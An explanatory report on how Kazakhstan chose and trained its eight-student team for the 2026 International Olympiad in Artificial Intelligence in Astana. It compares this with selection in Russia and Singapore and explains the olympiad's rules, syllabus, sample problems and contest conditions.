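# Kazakhstan's selection for the 2026 International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence in Astana

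## The April 2026 selection and the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence

The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI) is a yearly contest in which school students write and train machine-learning programs within a time limit. Its third edition took place in Astana, Kazakhstan, from 2 to 8 August 2026. Kazakhstan chooses its contestants through AI Olymp, a national olympiad for school students that first ran in 2025. More than 500 students applied to AI Olymp in 2026. In April the organisers gave medals to 23 of them and shortlisted 12 for the IOAI. Eight of the 12 competed in August, and all won medals, according to DKNews.kz's *Kazakhstan Wins Eight Medals at IOAI 2026, Ranks 6th Overall*.

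The Competitive Programming Federation of Kazakhstan (CPFED), a public association that promotes programming contests, runs AI Olymp. CPFED both picked the home team and was the main host of the IOAI. It took on the hosting at short notice, because until March 2026 the olympiad was planned for Abu Dhabi.

The International Artificial Intelligence Olympiad (IAIO) is a different contest from the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, despite the similar name. Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority launched it, according to the OECD.AI Policy Navigator's entry *International AI Olympiad* (2025). Its February 2026 edition in Ljubljana had 95 participants from 24 countries, according to uoi.ua.

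### Who runs the olympiad

The LERAI Foundation, a non-profit registered in Bulgaria in December 2023, set up the IOAI and remains the legal entity behind it. Under the regulations that IOAI (2025) adopted in July 2025, the highest body is a General Assembly, in which each accredited country or territory has one vote and each member of the International Board has two. LERAI can send up to three representatives with three votes each, so it has at most nine votes, while the countries and territories have more than a hundred if they all attend.

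LERAI's influence comes mainly from owning the name and logo, collecting the fees, approving spending and signing the contracts. The foundation may also take over the whole operation if the Board fails to meet or function for three months.

The Board sets strategy and reports to the Assembly. An International Scientific Committee oversees the syllabus and the problems, and elects the jury. The host country forms two committees, one for lodging, transport and venues, and one that prepares and tests the problems under the international committee's supervision. Under the regulations, nobody who worked on the Scientific Committee for a given year may lead a team that year. The rule applies to every country, but it matters most for the host because some of its people handle the problems before any contestant does.

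### Who may enter

IOAI's *Registration* required contestants in 2026 to be 20 or younger on 1 July and to have been in full-time primary or secondary education on or after 1 December 2025. A student who finished school in the spring of 2026 could therefore still compete in August. Home-schooled students qualified if on 1 December they had no school-leaving diploma and were working towards one.

A team has up to four students and an adult leader who does not compete. Each country could enter one team and, if there was room, a second, so a country could bring at most eight students. Kazakhstan used all eight places. At the standard rate, a country paid 2,100 euros for its first team and 3,500 euros for its second. These fees covered rooms, meals and local transport but not travel to Astana, visas or insurance. IOAI planned financial aid for 40 countries and territories in 2026.

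Each country largely decides how to pick its students, but they should qualify through country-wide competitions in AI, informatics, mathematics, linguistics or a related field. Those competitions must be open to all residents who go to school in the country and must not be run for profit. The second team must be chosen through a selection similar to the first team's. The Board can withdraw a country's accreditation if it finds significant inconsistencies in the selection, or if the country misses two olympiads in a row.

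### The contests

About a month before the olympiad, the organisers release the At-home round, a set of practice problems that do not count towards the medals, which only the main contest decides. In 2026 the round ran from 1 to 15 July, according to IOAI's *Community Meeting* (2026). The Times of Central Asia's *Astana Hosts Largest International AI Olympiad to Date* (2026) reports that it had three problems and that the first day of the main contest developed the same themes. A student who had skipped the practice would therefore have started that day at a disadvantage.

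The main contest is the Individual Contest, in which students work alone over two six-hour rounds. In Astana, the rounds took place on 4 and 6 August. The second round's problems have no counterpart in the At-home round. The combined score from both rounds determines who gets a medal.

English is the official language, and team leaders translate the problems for students who need it. According to the schedule in IOAI's *Republic of Kazakhstan*, leaders in Astana started translating at five in the morning on each contest day, then stayed in quarantine until half past nine, half an hour after their students had begun. The rules for the previous year's olympiad (IOAI, 2025) also forbade leaders to discuss the problems with anyone until the round was over, under penalty of team disqualification.

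The Team Challenge is a separate contest for whole teams, with its own trophies, and the organisers change its style every year. In 2024 they asked teams to use existing AI tools to design an album cover and a music video for a Bulgarian pop star. In 2026 the task was to program robots from the company Galbot. All teams competed in simulation on 3 August. The best ten then practised on physical robots from 4 to 6 August and competed in a final on 7 August. Those ten had a hard timetable because both rounds of the Individual Contest took place during the same three days as their practice.

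GAITE (Global AI Talent Empowerment) is an easier version of the Individual Contest for countries with little history in science olympiads. According to IOAI's *National Olympiad in AI (NOAI)*, the founders thought of it after the first olympiad, when they were looking for more countries to take part and noticed that some hardly ever appear at any international olympiad.

GAITE contestants work on the same days and for the same six hours as everyone else. Under the 2025 rules, their first-day problems resembled those of the main contest, their second-day problems were simpler, and they could ask for hints on both days. They have a separate ranking and receive awards instead of medals.

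A country may send one team to GAITE and cannot enter the main contest in the same year. It may stay in GAITE for at most five years, and IOAI does not let it return once it has moved up to the main contest. Moving up early therefore carries some risk, because the students gain a chance at medals but permanently lose the hints. At the end of June 2026, seven of the 131 accredited countries and territories were in GAITE.

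The 2026 programme also included an AI Models Track, in which AI systems attempted the same type of problems as the students and competed in a separate ranking.

### From Burgas to Astana

The first IOAI took place in Burgas, Bulgaria, from 8 to 15 August 2024, with 41 teams from 32 countries and territories, including Kazakhstan. The Times of Central Asia's figure of nearly 200 students probably includes adults, since 41 teams of four would make 164 students, and one leader per team would bring the total to about 200.

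The second olympiad, in Beijing in August 2025, was much larger. The Times of Central Asia reports 310 students from 63 countries and territories. Korzhumbayev, in *Kazakhstan ranks among the global leaders at the Artificial Intelligence Olympiad*, reports 77 teams from 61 countries, which is nearly the same number of students.

The published counts for Astana disagree, mostly because they cover different things. Some are registration figures, which don't show who attended. IOAI, for example, reported 103 countries and territories with more than 120 teams at one point before the event, and 106 countries and territories on 30 June.

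Other counts include adults as well as students. DKNews.kz's *500 Young AI Talents from 103 Countries Gather in Astana* reports that nearly 500 people were expected, including mentors and delegation leaders. Safin's figure of "around 500" in *IOAI 2026* includes mentors and jury members. Astana Hub, a local partner of the olympiad, reported around 500 participants from 110 countries and territories.

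The Times of Central Asia and the city government's site, astana.kz, both report more than 500 students from 106 countries. That total would require at least 126 full teams, which is possible, but it seems more likely that the figure counts everyone present, not only students.

Turkey's science agency, TÜBİTAK, sent a team and gives a more exact number. Its *A Proud Achievement At The 3rd International Olympiad In Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published two weeks after the closing ceremony, reports 473 students from 108 countries. Another count, 465 students from 105 countries, differs too little to matter much. JetBrains' *Cyprus IOAI Team Training* gives a lower count of 440 participants in 118 teams from 95 countries. It may leave out the GAITE teams, though this is a guess.

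TÜBİTAK's figure of 473 is the best one to use because it counts only students, dates from after the event, and fits the number of teams that had registered. By that count, the field in Astana was about 53% larger than the one in Beijing, less than the "more than 60%" that The Times of Central Asia calculated from its higher total. The olympiad still more than doubled in two years. IOAI has announced that the national programme AI Singapore and Nanyang Technological University will host the next edition in Singapore from 4 to 10 July 2027.

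### The move from Abu Dhabi

The third olympiad was originally planned for Abu Dhabi, according to IOAI's *2026 United Arab Emirates*, with the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a graduate university specialising in AI, as the main host. The planned dates were the same, 2 to 8 August.

On 21 March 2026 Elena Marinova, co-founder of the IOAI and chair of its Board, told the member countries in a letter that the olympiad would move to Astana (IOAI, 2026). She attributed the decision to "recent developments in the Middle East" and the safety of the contestants, and said it was made jointly with MBZUAI, which had already put considerable work into the preparations. The first teams were due to arrive nineteen weeks later.

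In the letter, Marinova listed the criteria for choosing a new host: contestants' safety, ease of travel, the local organisers' experience and preparation, government support, and whether the dates could be kept. Marinova cited the US State Department's travel advice, which placed Kazakhstan at Level 1, the lowest level of caution, and noted that most nationalities could get visas quickly online.

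The local team was CPFED, which had recently hosted the international chemistry and biology olympiads and the World Finals of the ICPC, the main programming contest for university students. That experience probably mattered a good deal because the event had to keep its dates, and CPFED already knew how to lodge and feed several hundred teenagers and run a contest hall for them. Marinova thanked other countries for offers of support but did not name them, so how Astana compared with the alternatives is not public.

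Within about a month the organisers had chosen two venues, which IOAI (2026) announced after an online meeting with member countries in April. The Kazakh National University of Sports provided the contest hall and canteen, and Alem.ai, a new centre for AI training and research in Astana, hosted the robot final. UNESCO had agreed to be patron, and a detailed agenda was still to come.

Some of the practical work ran late, but the organisers did not have to move their dates. By 30 June, the day before the At-home round was due to open, they had arranged all the jury's travel, and 125 applicants had filled in the visa form. The organisers had a hotel with 54 rooms but no prices, only an assurance that a night would cost less than 100 euros per person. They promised the details within two weeks. Instructions for the Team Challenge were due on 10 July, little more than three weeks before the first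 robot round.

### A few terms from machine learning

In an ordinary programming contest, students write out the steps that lead to the right answer. IOAI problems instead use machine learning, in which students write a program that learns a rule from examples. Half a dozen terms are enough to follow these problems.

Suppose the task is to sort photographs of leaves into healthy and diseased. The *model* is a program that takes in a photograph and gives one of the two answers. A large set of adjustable numbers inside the program determines which answer it gives for each photograph. The *training data* are photographs labelled with the correct answer. During training, an algorithm repeatedly runs the model on these photographs, measures the errors and changes the numbers slightly to reduce the errors.

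A *metric* is the formula that turns a model's answers into a score. The simplest is accuracy, the share of answers that are right, but it can be misleading. If 95 leaves in 100 are healthy, a program that labels every leaf "healthy" is 95% accurate but never finds a diseased one. Metrics like the F1 score are designed for such cases. The F1 score combines the share of leaves marked as diseased that really are diseased with the share of diseased leaves that the model finds. The program that labels every leaf "healthy" gets an F1 score of zero.

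A *baseline* is a simple solution that the organisers supply with a problem. Contestants earn points only by improving on its result. If the baseline for the leaves were the program that always answers "healthy", and the metric were accuracy, a student would need more than 95% to earn any points.

A model's score on its training data is a poor measure of how well it works, because the model can fit those photographs closely and still fail on new ones. The organisers therefore hold back two further sets. They score submissions on the *validation set* during the contest, so that students can see whether a change has helped, and use the hidden *test set* for the final score.

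Two sets are necessary because students submit many times and keep the version that scored best, and part of that best score is luck. Suppose a model that is right 80% of the time in the long run is scored on a validation set of 100 photographs. Chance alone will typically move its score about four points up or down. If a student submits 20 equally good models with unrelated chance errors, the highest score will average about 87%. On a fresh test set, the model with that score should fall back to about 80%.

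## How Kazakhstan chose and trained its team

CPFED picked the team in stages. Students applied and took part in an online round, the best came to Astana for a final, and the best finalists went onto a shortlist of 12. The contest was open to grades 9 to 12, roughly ages 14 to 18, according to CPFED's registration page.

DKNews.kz reports that CPFED invited 40 students to the final, where they worked on practical problems for two days. They made up 8% of the 500 applicants. Twelve of the finalists reached the shortlist, and eight of those competed in August. About 1.6% of applicants made the team, but that figure probably makes the contest look harder than it was, because applying takes little effort and some applicants may never have attempted the online problems.

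Most eliminations happened online, and students who reached Astana had a good chance of a medal. CPFED awarded 23 medals, enough for 57.5% of the 40 finalists, assuming that only finalists could win them. At least 11 medallists did not make the shortlist.

The first AI Olymp, in the spring of 2025, had followed much the same plan. El.kz's *Astana hosts 1st ever Republican Olympiad on AI among schoolchildren* (2025) reports 40 finalists and two five-hour rounds, so the finalists competed for ten hours, compared with twelve at the IOAI. They also heard lectures by AI specialists. CPFED ran the event with DSML.KZ, a Kazakh community of data scientists, and half of the finalists won medals and prizes. According to Astana Hub, the organisers were generous with medals to keep students interested in AI and programming. The top 12 were invited to training camps, after which CPFED planned to form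 the team for Beijing.

### How 12 became eight

The April 2026 announcement said that the top 12 would represent Kazakhstan at the IOAI, but a country may enter only eight students. The 12 were most likely a shortlist for the team. CPFED had also shortlisted 12 students in 2025, and eight of them went to Beijing after the camps. DKNews.kz lists "intensive training camps" among the steps in the 2026 preparation too.

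CPFED does not appear to have published its criteria for the last cut in either year, though that cut decided the outcome for a third of the shortlist. The 12 may have sat another exam, or CPFED may have combined their April scores with the coaches' opinions. Someone may also have withdrawn.

### The eight students and their schools

DKNews.kz names the eight members of the 2026 team and their schools. Four of the eight had already competed in Beijing, according to Astana Hub's list of the 2025 team.

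| Student | School | On the 2025 team |
|---|---|---|
| Dauzhan Beketov | Lyceum No. 165, Almaty | Yes |
| Sultanbi Isatai | Nazarbayev Intellectual School of Chemistry and Biology, Karaganda | Yes |
| Abu Kanabek | Republican Physics and Mathematics School, Almaty | Yes |
| Zhanibek Kassymkhan | Nazarbayev Intellectual School, Taldykorgan | Yes |
| Alem Amenov | Bilim-Innovation Lyceum, Semey | No |
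| Islamnur Khusainov | Nazarbayev Intellectual School of Physics and Mathematics, Taraz | No |
| Ulugbek Usmanov | Nazarbayev Intellectual School of Physics and Mathematics, Taraz | No |
| Dinmukhammed Yntykbay | Nazarbayev Intellectual School of Physics and Mathematics, Taraz | No |

Five of the eight came from Nazarbayev Intellectual Schools (NIS), a network of state-funded schools for gifted children. Each school concentrates either on physics and mathematics or on chemistry and biology. Children usually enter in grade 7, at about age 12, after a competitive test in mathematics, reasoning and languages. Most Kazakh schools finish at grade 11, but NIS continues to grade 12, so its students can enter AI Olymp for an extra year.

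The Republican Physics and Mathematics School is an older selective school with its own entrance exam. The Bilim-Innovation lyceums grew out of the Kazakh-Turkish lyceums of the 1990s and also admit students by exam. Lyceum No. 165 is a city school in Almaty. (A lyceum is a secondary school with an advanced programme, often in mathematics and science.)

At least seven of the eight students had therefore passed a competitive entrance exam years before they applied to AI Olymp. The same kinds of school produce Kazakhstan's best young programmers. *Kazakh school students win four medals at the International olympiad in informatics* (2025) lists three silver medallists at that year's olympiad, which tests algorithmic programming. One attended the Republican Physics and Mathematics School, one a Bilim-Innovation lyceum and one a Nazarbayev Intellectual School.

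Another CPFED contest, the Documentolog x CPFED Olymp, has two divisions to account for the gap between schools. One is for students from lyceums, private schools and specialised schools, and the other is for students from ordinary city and rural schools. Forty students from each division reach the final. The registration page lists no such divisions for AI Olymp.

None of the eight attended a school in Astana, the host city, and only two came from Almaty, the largest city. Three of the four newcomers attended the same school in Taraz, a much smaller city in the south. That suggests good teaching or an active club there, although three students in one year could also be a coincidence.

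### Training and the European olympiad

CPFED led the training, with support from the ministries responsible for AI and for education. DKNews.kz describes a year-long process of selection, camps, specialised AI lessons and work with leading Kazakh coaches. A newcomer who reached the shortlist in April had at most four months in the national squad before the olympiad began. The returning students had an advantage because they had been through the camps and an IOAI the year before.

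Some of the money came from business. Safin reports that Kaspi.kz, a Kazakh payments and e-commerce company and the general partner of IOAI 2026, works with CPFED and helps prepare the national team for international contests.

Students also found training outside CPFED. The Institute of Smart Systems and Artificial Intelligence (ISSAI) at Nazarbayev University in Astana runs a summer research programme for school students. In March 2025 the institute gave places to three winners of an AI olympiad, all from Nazarbayev Intellectual Schools (ISSAI, 2025). One was Kassymkhan, who would compete for Kazakhstan in 2025 and 2026.

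The five-week programme ended on 10 July and had 41 participants (ISSAI, 2025). In the first week, researchers taught classes on language models, computer vision and related subjects. The students then spent four weeks on projects under a mentor. Kassymkhan's group worked on a chatbot and a system for cloning voices. Two other members of that year's national team, Batyr Yerdenov and Sultanbek Sary, also attended.

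This is quite different from practising for an olympiad, because a project group has weeks to combine existing models into something that works, while an IOAI contestant has only hours to raise a score. Still, a student who has spent a month training and repairing models will probably lose less time when something breaks in a contest.

The 2026 team had a rehearsal much more like the IOAI. Korzhumbayev (2026), in *Kazakh Students Win Gold at European AI Olympiad*, reports that four team members competed online in EUROAI 2026, a new regional olympiad held in Cluj-Napoca, Romania, from 14 to 19 July. As at the IOAI, students worked individually over two days, on problems that included computer vision and language processing. Kanabek won gold, Beketov and Khusainov won silver, and Isatai won bronze.

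EUROAI began two days before the At-home round ended and finished two weeks before the IOAI opened. That left time to work on weak points, but not to learn a new area. Because the four took part remotely, they got no practice working in a hall with several hundred other contestants.

### How Russia and Singapore choose

IOAI leaves training to each country. It states that it runs no paid training camps outside its official programme, and that attending an independent camp does not affect a student's selection or eligibility. Countries train their teams in quite different ways, and Russia and Singapore have described their training in more detail than Kazakhstan has.

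In Russia, Central University in Moscow prepares the team together with the AI Alliance, an association of technology companies. Central University has published the selection rules in *Критерии отбора команд для участия в Международной олимпиаде по искусственному интеллекту (IOAI)* (criteria for selecting teams for the IOAI). Candidates qualify for the selection through their results in 14 listed contests, then go through an online round and an in-person stage.

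A candidate can earn up to 800 points: 600 for the in-person stage, 100 for results at earlier olympiads, and 100 for the coaches' opinion together with an extra exam for some students. The coaches can call a student to the extra exam if they suspect cheating. If two students tie, the one who did better in the in-person stage ranks higher.

The in-person stage in 2026 was the Northern Eurasia Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, which was both a training camp and a contest. It ran from 2 to 8 May, according to Central University's *Northern Eurasia Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence 2026*. AI Alliance's *The Russian National Team for the International AI Olympiad (IOAI 2026)* (2026) reports that 60 students from 23 cities attended. They heard 13 lectures, competed for more than 30 hours and worked on 12 problems, twice as many as in the IOAI's whole Individual Contest. The 2025 edition had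 eight problems, according to IOAI's *Northern Eurasia OAI 2025* (2025).

The organisers named the eight team members based on the competition results, without a shortlist. Two months of individual training followed. AI Alliance's *For the third consecutive year, the Russian high school team* (2026) lists nine coaches, two of whom hold the top competition rank on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests.

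AI Singapore runs Singapore's national olympiad, while Nanyang Technological University (NTU) chooses and trains the international team, according to AI Singapore's *About NOAI and the IOAI Pathway*. Students of any nationality at eligible schools can enter the national olympiad, but only citizens and permanent residents can represent the country.

The national olympiad starts with a fast multiple-choice test. The 2027 version will have 150 questions in an hour and a half, or 36 seconds per question. The test has little in common with an IOAI problem. Its purpose, according to AI Singapore's *FAQs*, is to cut the field efficiently to 150 finalists. AI Singapore limits how many finalists can come from one school but does not publish the numbers. The 2026 final had 20 multiple-choice questions and three programming problems.

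About 60 of the finalists could then take NTU's own test of AI problems and coding tasks. NTU's *Preparing Singapore's IOAI Team* (2026) reports that ten students went on to a five-day residential camp in June and that NTU chose eight of them afterwards. Three of the eight came from one school, Raffles Institution, so the quota in the early stages did not prevent a concentration like Kazakhstan's in Taraz.

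| | Kazakhstan | Russia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in the main final | 40 | 60 | 150 |
| Work in the final | Two days of practical problems | 12 problems in more than 30 hours | 20 multiple-choice questions and three programming problems |
| Next step | Shortlist of 12 | Team named directly | Test for about 60, then a camp for ten |
| Team | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Countries can also use a regional olympiad as an official qualifying round. According to the AI Alliance, IOAI has such contests for the Asia-Pacific, Europe, Africa and the Americas. A country with few specialists then doesn't have to write its own problems, but it doesn't choose the date or format.

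### What one exam can miss

A student's score on a single exam depends partly on ability and partly on luck, so selectors have to decide how far to trust it. Luck can affect scores a lot in machine learning contests. There are only a few problems, so a student who misses the main idea in one loses a large part of the total. A model's measured score also varies by chance, as it did with the leaf photographs. And some students will be ill or tired on the day of the exam.

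Suppose one student averages 70 points over many exams and another averages 60. Each student's scores vary independently around their average, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten points. The difference between their scores on one exam then has a standard deviation of about 14 points (ten times the square root of two), so the weaker student will come out ahead about 24% of the time.

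Averaging the results of two exams reduces this to about 16%, and averaging four reduces it to about 8%. Each added exam lowers it by less than the one before.

These gains depend on the selectors adding the scores together. If they instead eliminate students at each stage and start again from zero, each extra stage makes it more likely that one bad day will eliminate a good student. If the pass mark is 60, the student who averages 70 will fail a single exam about 16% of the time. If the student must pass three such exams in a row, the chance of failing at least one is about 40%.

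Selectors can reduce this danger by letting more students through the early rounds. Kazakhstan let 40 students through its online round for eight places, or five per place. A student who belonged in the top eight would have been eliminated there only by finishing 41st or lower, which would take a very bad day or a technical failure. Russia had 7.5 students per place at its camp.

The later cuts were tighter. In Kazakhstan, the April final left 12 students for eight places, so a deserving student who finished 12th could still recover at the camp, but one who finished 13th could not. In Singapore, NTU's selection test reduced the field from about 60 to ten, and the camp could then change the outcome for only two students. Russia avoided a separate late cut by scoring 12 problems together and giving that total most of the weight, so its system probably depends the least of the three on any one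 day.

The results of Kazakhstan's own students illustrate how much the order can change between contests. The four Kazakh entrants at EUROAI fell into three medal classes, which ranked five of the six possible pairs of students. At the IOAI, about two weeks later, three of those five pairs finished in the opposite order. Beketov, who placed behind Kanabek at EUROAI in July, came second overall at the IOAI in August. A selector with one place to fill and only the EUROAI results to go on would not have chosen Beketov. Four students are too few to measure how much the order typically changes, and some of the change may come from what they learned between the two contests.

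### What a camp adds

Holding a camp before the final choice gives selectors more results, including more recent ones. Students new to machine learning may improve quickly with proper teaching, and an exam in April can't show that. In Singapore's 2025 selection, for example, shortlisted students trained for five weekends and attended a week-long residential camp before taking the final selection test (NTU, 2025).

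Coaches at a camp can also watch how students work. NTU says its 2026 training focused on abilities that ordinary exams measure badly, such as judging which type of model suits a problem. Russia's coaches consider teamwork, English, initiative and independence as well as results. English helps contestants read documentation, but teamwork matters less for the medals because it does not directly help in the Individual Contest and counts mainly in the Team Challenge.

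The drawback is that the coaches' opinion is hard to check. It counts for only 100 points out of 800, but it can decide the last place because the students competing for that place are likely to have similar exam scores. A candidate who leads by 40 points on the problems can still lose the place if the coaches rate a rival 50 points higher. Russian candidates at least know beforehand how many points the coaches can award, while Kazakhstan's 12 may not have known.

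The order of training and selection also affects who benefits. When a camp comes before the final selection, as in Singapore and apparently in Kazakhstan, students who don't make the team still get the training and may return stronger the next year. Russia also taught all 60 students at its camp, but it gave the two months of individual coaching only to the eight it had already chosen, who could prepare without worrying about their places.

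Camps vary a good deal in length. In April 2026, the United Kingdom brought eight students to King's College, Cambridge, for a weekend of lectures and practice papers, according to CHIA (2026), a Cambridge research centre that helped run the camp. Russia prepared for longer and won seven gold medals in Astana, but the results of one olympiad can't show how much the longer preparation helped. Russia also has a much larger population to choose from than Kazakhstan or Singapore, and many more contests in which to find students.

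### Past medallists or newcomers

Medals from earlier years are also evidence of a student's ability, and India considers such results at the entry stage. Its national olympiad begins with an online test, but ACM India, the computing society that runs it, also offers direct entry to top olympiad performers, according to *ACM India unveils National AI Olympiad 2026 to spot school talent* (2025).

Russia gives past results very little weight once the selection has begun. A gold medal at the previous IOAI earns 20 points, or 2.5% of the maximum. This can decide between two students with close scores, but it can't make up for a bad result at the camp. By then the medal is up to nine months old, and the other candidates have had time to catch up.

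Choosing a newcomer also helps because a student who goes to one olympiad with a year or two of school left can return with experience. Kazakhstan gained from this in 2026, when half of its team had been to Beijing. Singapore had only one returning member, Matthias Wang, but its team still won seven medals, according to NTU, so a mostly new team can do well if its training is good.

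## What contestants have to build

Contestants must write a program that learns from data for every problem in the Individual Contest, and a syllabus limits which methods they need to know. IOAI's Scientific Committee updates the syllabus each year. The 2026 version (IOAI, 2025) is three pages long and has 60 entries in four areas.

Each entry is labelled "Theory", "Practice" or "Both". "Theory" means that students should understand how a method works, and "Practice" means that they should be able to choose the method, run it in code and interpret the results. IOAI gives the example of Adam, a popular algorithm for adjusting a model's numbers during training. Contestants should know when and how to use Adam, but they don't need to know its inner workings.

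Of the 60 entries, 35 are practice only, 24 combine theory and practice, and one is theory only. The theory-only entry covers underfitting, where a model is too simple to capture the pattern in the data, and overfitting, where a model fits its training data too closely.

| Area | Entries | What a student must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational skills and classical machine learning | 25 | Prepare data in Python, choose a standard method and measure fairly how well it works |
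| Neural networks and deep learning | 18 | Build and train a neural network, and explain how the training changes it |
| Computer vision | 10 | Adapt an existing image model to classify pictures, find objects in them or trace their outlines |
| Language processing and audio | 7 | Adapt existing language and speech models to a new problem |

Classical machine learning covers older methods that still work well on tables of figures. A decision tree, for example, applies a series of tests to each row of the table to produce an answer. This area also includes filling in missing values and setting aside data for checking.

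Theory matters most in the second area, where 11 of the 18 entries are marked "both". A neural network consists of layers of simple calculations. Students must understand backpropagation, which calculates how much each adjustable number contributed to the network's error.

Of the ten computer vision entries, students need to know the theory of only one, the convolutional layer, which slides a small filter across a picture to detect patterns such as edges. They only need to be able to use the other nine in practice. Work on language and audio mostly starts from pretrained models, which others have already trained on large amounts of text or speech.

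At a meeting in May 2026, IOAI (2026) described the updated syllabus as broader and named five topics: transformers, embeddings, audio models, diffusion models and systems that combine several kinds of data. Transformers are the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, and students must be able to explain how they process text and images. Students must also understand and use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words, pictures or sounds, with similar lists for similar things. Diffusion models make pictures by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Students need only be able to use diffusion models and audio models.

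### The At-home problems

The At-home round let teams learn the contest platform before they travelled, according to IOAI (2026). The Times of Central Asia describes two of the three problems, one involving a delivery robot and the other a guessing game.

Students trained a model to guide the delivery robot to a package and then to the correct destination while avoiding obstacles. A common method for such problems is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries moves and receives a reward when they turn out well. Reinforcement learning is not on the 2026 syllabus, but in June IOAI listed it among the subjects on which teams could ask former contestants for advice.

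A student could stay within the syllabus by turning the problem into classification, like sorting leaves into healthy and diseased. An ordinary route-finding program would first find good routes on many practice maps. Each step of these routes would then become a training example, with the map and the robot's position as input and the next move as the correct answer.

One easy mistake is to omit from the input whether the robot is carrying the package. The robot may need to turn left at a given crossing before it has collected the package and right afterwards. Without that information, the training data will contain two different answers for the same input, and the model can't learn both.

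The other trap is that small errors add up over a long route. A model that picks the right move 98% of the time will complete a 50-move route without an error only about 36% of the time. A single wrong move can also take the robot to a place that none of the training routes passed through, where the next move is more likely to be wrong. Adding training routes that start from such places helps.

#### Finding one animal in 1,400

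The guessing game was a version of Twenty Questions. A program could ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions to identify the hidden animal from about 1,400 possibilities.

If every question divides the remaining animals exactly in half, 10 questions can distinguish 2^10 = 1,024 animals, which is not quite enough, and 11 can distinguish 2,048. A program with perfect questions therefore needs at most 11, four fewer than the limit.

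Real questions rarely divide the animals so evenly. To work out what an uneven question costs, it helps to measure information in bits, where one bit is the amount gained from a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Finding one animal among 1,400 equally likely ones takes log2(1,400), or about 10.5 bits. If the chance of a "yes" is p, the answer gives on average

H(p) = −p × log2(p) − (1 − p) × log2(1 − p) bits.

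If a question splits the animals 80/20, the formula gives 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or about 0.72 bits. At that rate, the program needs about 14.5 questions on average to collect 10.5 bits.

An average of 14.5 questions is just under the limit of 15, but many games need more than 15. When each question splits the animals 80/20, the more common answer removes only a fifth of them. To narrow the list to one animal in 15 questions, the program needs the rarer answer at least three times, which happens in only about 60% of games.

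| Split at every question | Bits per question | Average questions needed | Games narrowed to one animal within 15 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1.00 | 10.5 | 100% |
| 60/40 | 0.97 | 10.8 | 100% |
| 70/30 | 0.88 | 11.9 | 87% |
| 80/20 | 0.72 | 14.5 | 60% |
| 90/10 | 0.47 | 22.3 | 18% |

A program that always finds a 60/40 split is nearly as good as one that always finds an even split, but narrow questions such as "Is it a kind of bear?" waste most of a turn early in the game.

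One way to build the program is to start with a table that has a row for each animal and a column for each possible question. At each turn, the program picks the question that comes closest to halving the remaining animals, then removes those that don't fit the answer. Decision trees choose questions in much the same way, so a student who had studied that part of the syllabus would already know the main idea.

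Filling in the table is harder. With 200 possible questions, it has 280,000 cells, far too many to complete by hand. A language model can fill them in, but some of its answers will be wrong, and some questions, such as whether a hippopotamus lives in water, are debatable.

If one answer in 20 disagrees with the table, and the errors are independent, all 11 answers will agree with it in only 57% of games. In the other 43%, a program that removes every animal that doesn't fit will remove the right one. It is safer to give each animal a probability. With this error rate, the program would multiply that probability by 0.95 if an answer fits and by 0.05 if it doesn't, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to one. Later answers can then raise an animal's probability again after one bad answer.

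These errors also use up most of the spare questions. An evenly balanced question with a 5% error rate gives only about 0.71 bits of information, so even an ideal program needs more than 14 questions on average.

### Six hours in the contest hall

On contest days in Astana, students arrived at the hall between 8:00 and 8:30 and worked from 9:00 to 15:00, according to IOAI's *Schedule*. They also had a compulsory practice session on the morning before the first round. Each round had three problems, which left an average of two hours per problem.

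Contestants wrote code in Python and mainly used Jupyter Notebook, according to The Times of Central Asia. A notebook is a document of short code blocks, with the result of each block shown below it. Students can change one block and run it again without repeating the slow steps before it.

This convenience can hide errors. If a student runs the blocks out of order, or deletes one whose result is still in memory, the notebook may work on the student's machine but fail when a grading server runs it from top to bottom. Restarting the notebook and running every block in order before submitting catches most such errors.

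IOAI's 2026 rules had a technical appendix covering the platform, libraries, hardware, websites and limits on evaluation. The equipment and conduct details below come from the 2025 rules, and some may have changed for Astana.

In Beijing, IOAI gave all contestants the same type of laptop and access to a graphics processor (GPU) with at least 24 gigabytes of memory. GPUs speed up training because they do many simple calculations at once. Students could ask to bring their own keyboard or mouse but not a second screen. The organisers monitored and recorded every screen.

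GPU memory limits the size of the model a student can train. Standard training with Adam takes about 16 bytes for each parameter: four for the parameter itself, four for the direction in which to change it, and eight for two running averages. A GPU with 24 gigabytes can therefore train a model with at most about 1.5 billion parameters this way, and fewer in practice because intermediate results also take up memory. To adapt a larger model, students need methods that train only a small share of its parameters. The syllabus includes these methods.

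The software included PyTorch for neural networks, scikit-learn for classical methods and several libraries for text and images. It did not include TensorFlow or Keras, two other well-known tools for neural networks, so a student who had learned only those would have had to switch before the olympiad. Contestants could open a few websites, mostly documentation, and use one supplied chatbot. They could not download pretrained models, but could use those that came with the installed libraries.

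Contestants could ask only yes-or-no questions about a problem. If the organisers gave a substantial reply, they sent it to everyone. Contestants raised a coloured card to report a broken computer or network, and they could ask for extra time if the fault was serious.

After each submission, contestants saw their own score on the validation set, the baseline's score and the best score anyone had reached so far, but not their rank. The best score can help a student decide what to do next. A student at 71% accuracy when the best is 72% has little to gain and should probably try another problem, but one at 71% when the best is 90% has most likely missed an important idea.

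In the 2026 contest for AI systems, IOAI also limited each system to 50 submissions per problem and aimed to keep each run under 30 minutes. It described the setup as "analogous" to the students'. If students had the same limit, they could have made a submission every 2.4 minutes, so run time probably mattered more than the number allowed. With ten-minute runs, one after another, a student could fit only 36 into the round.

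Training also had to finish within the six hours, as IOAI gave no extra time for it in 2025. A student whose model took 40 minutes to train had to start the last attempt more than 40 minutes before the round ended, to leave time for submitting.

### What makes a good problem

The organisers want problems that students can't solve by running a standard program and waiting. IOAI's *Call For Tasks*, written for the 2027 olympiad, refers to this as "hammer resistance", where a hammer is a general-purpose method that works on almost anything. A good problem should need several separate ideas and give some points for each. It should also run in under ten minutes on a T4, a modest GPU, so students spend their time thinking instead of waiting.

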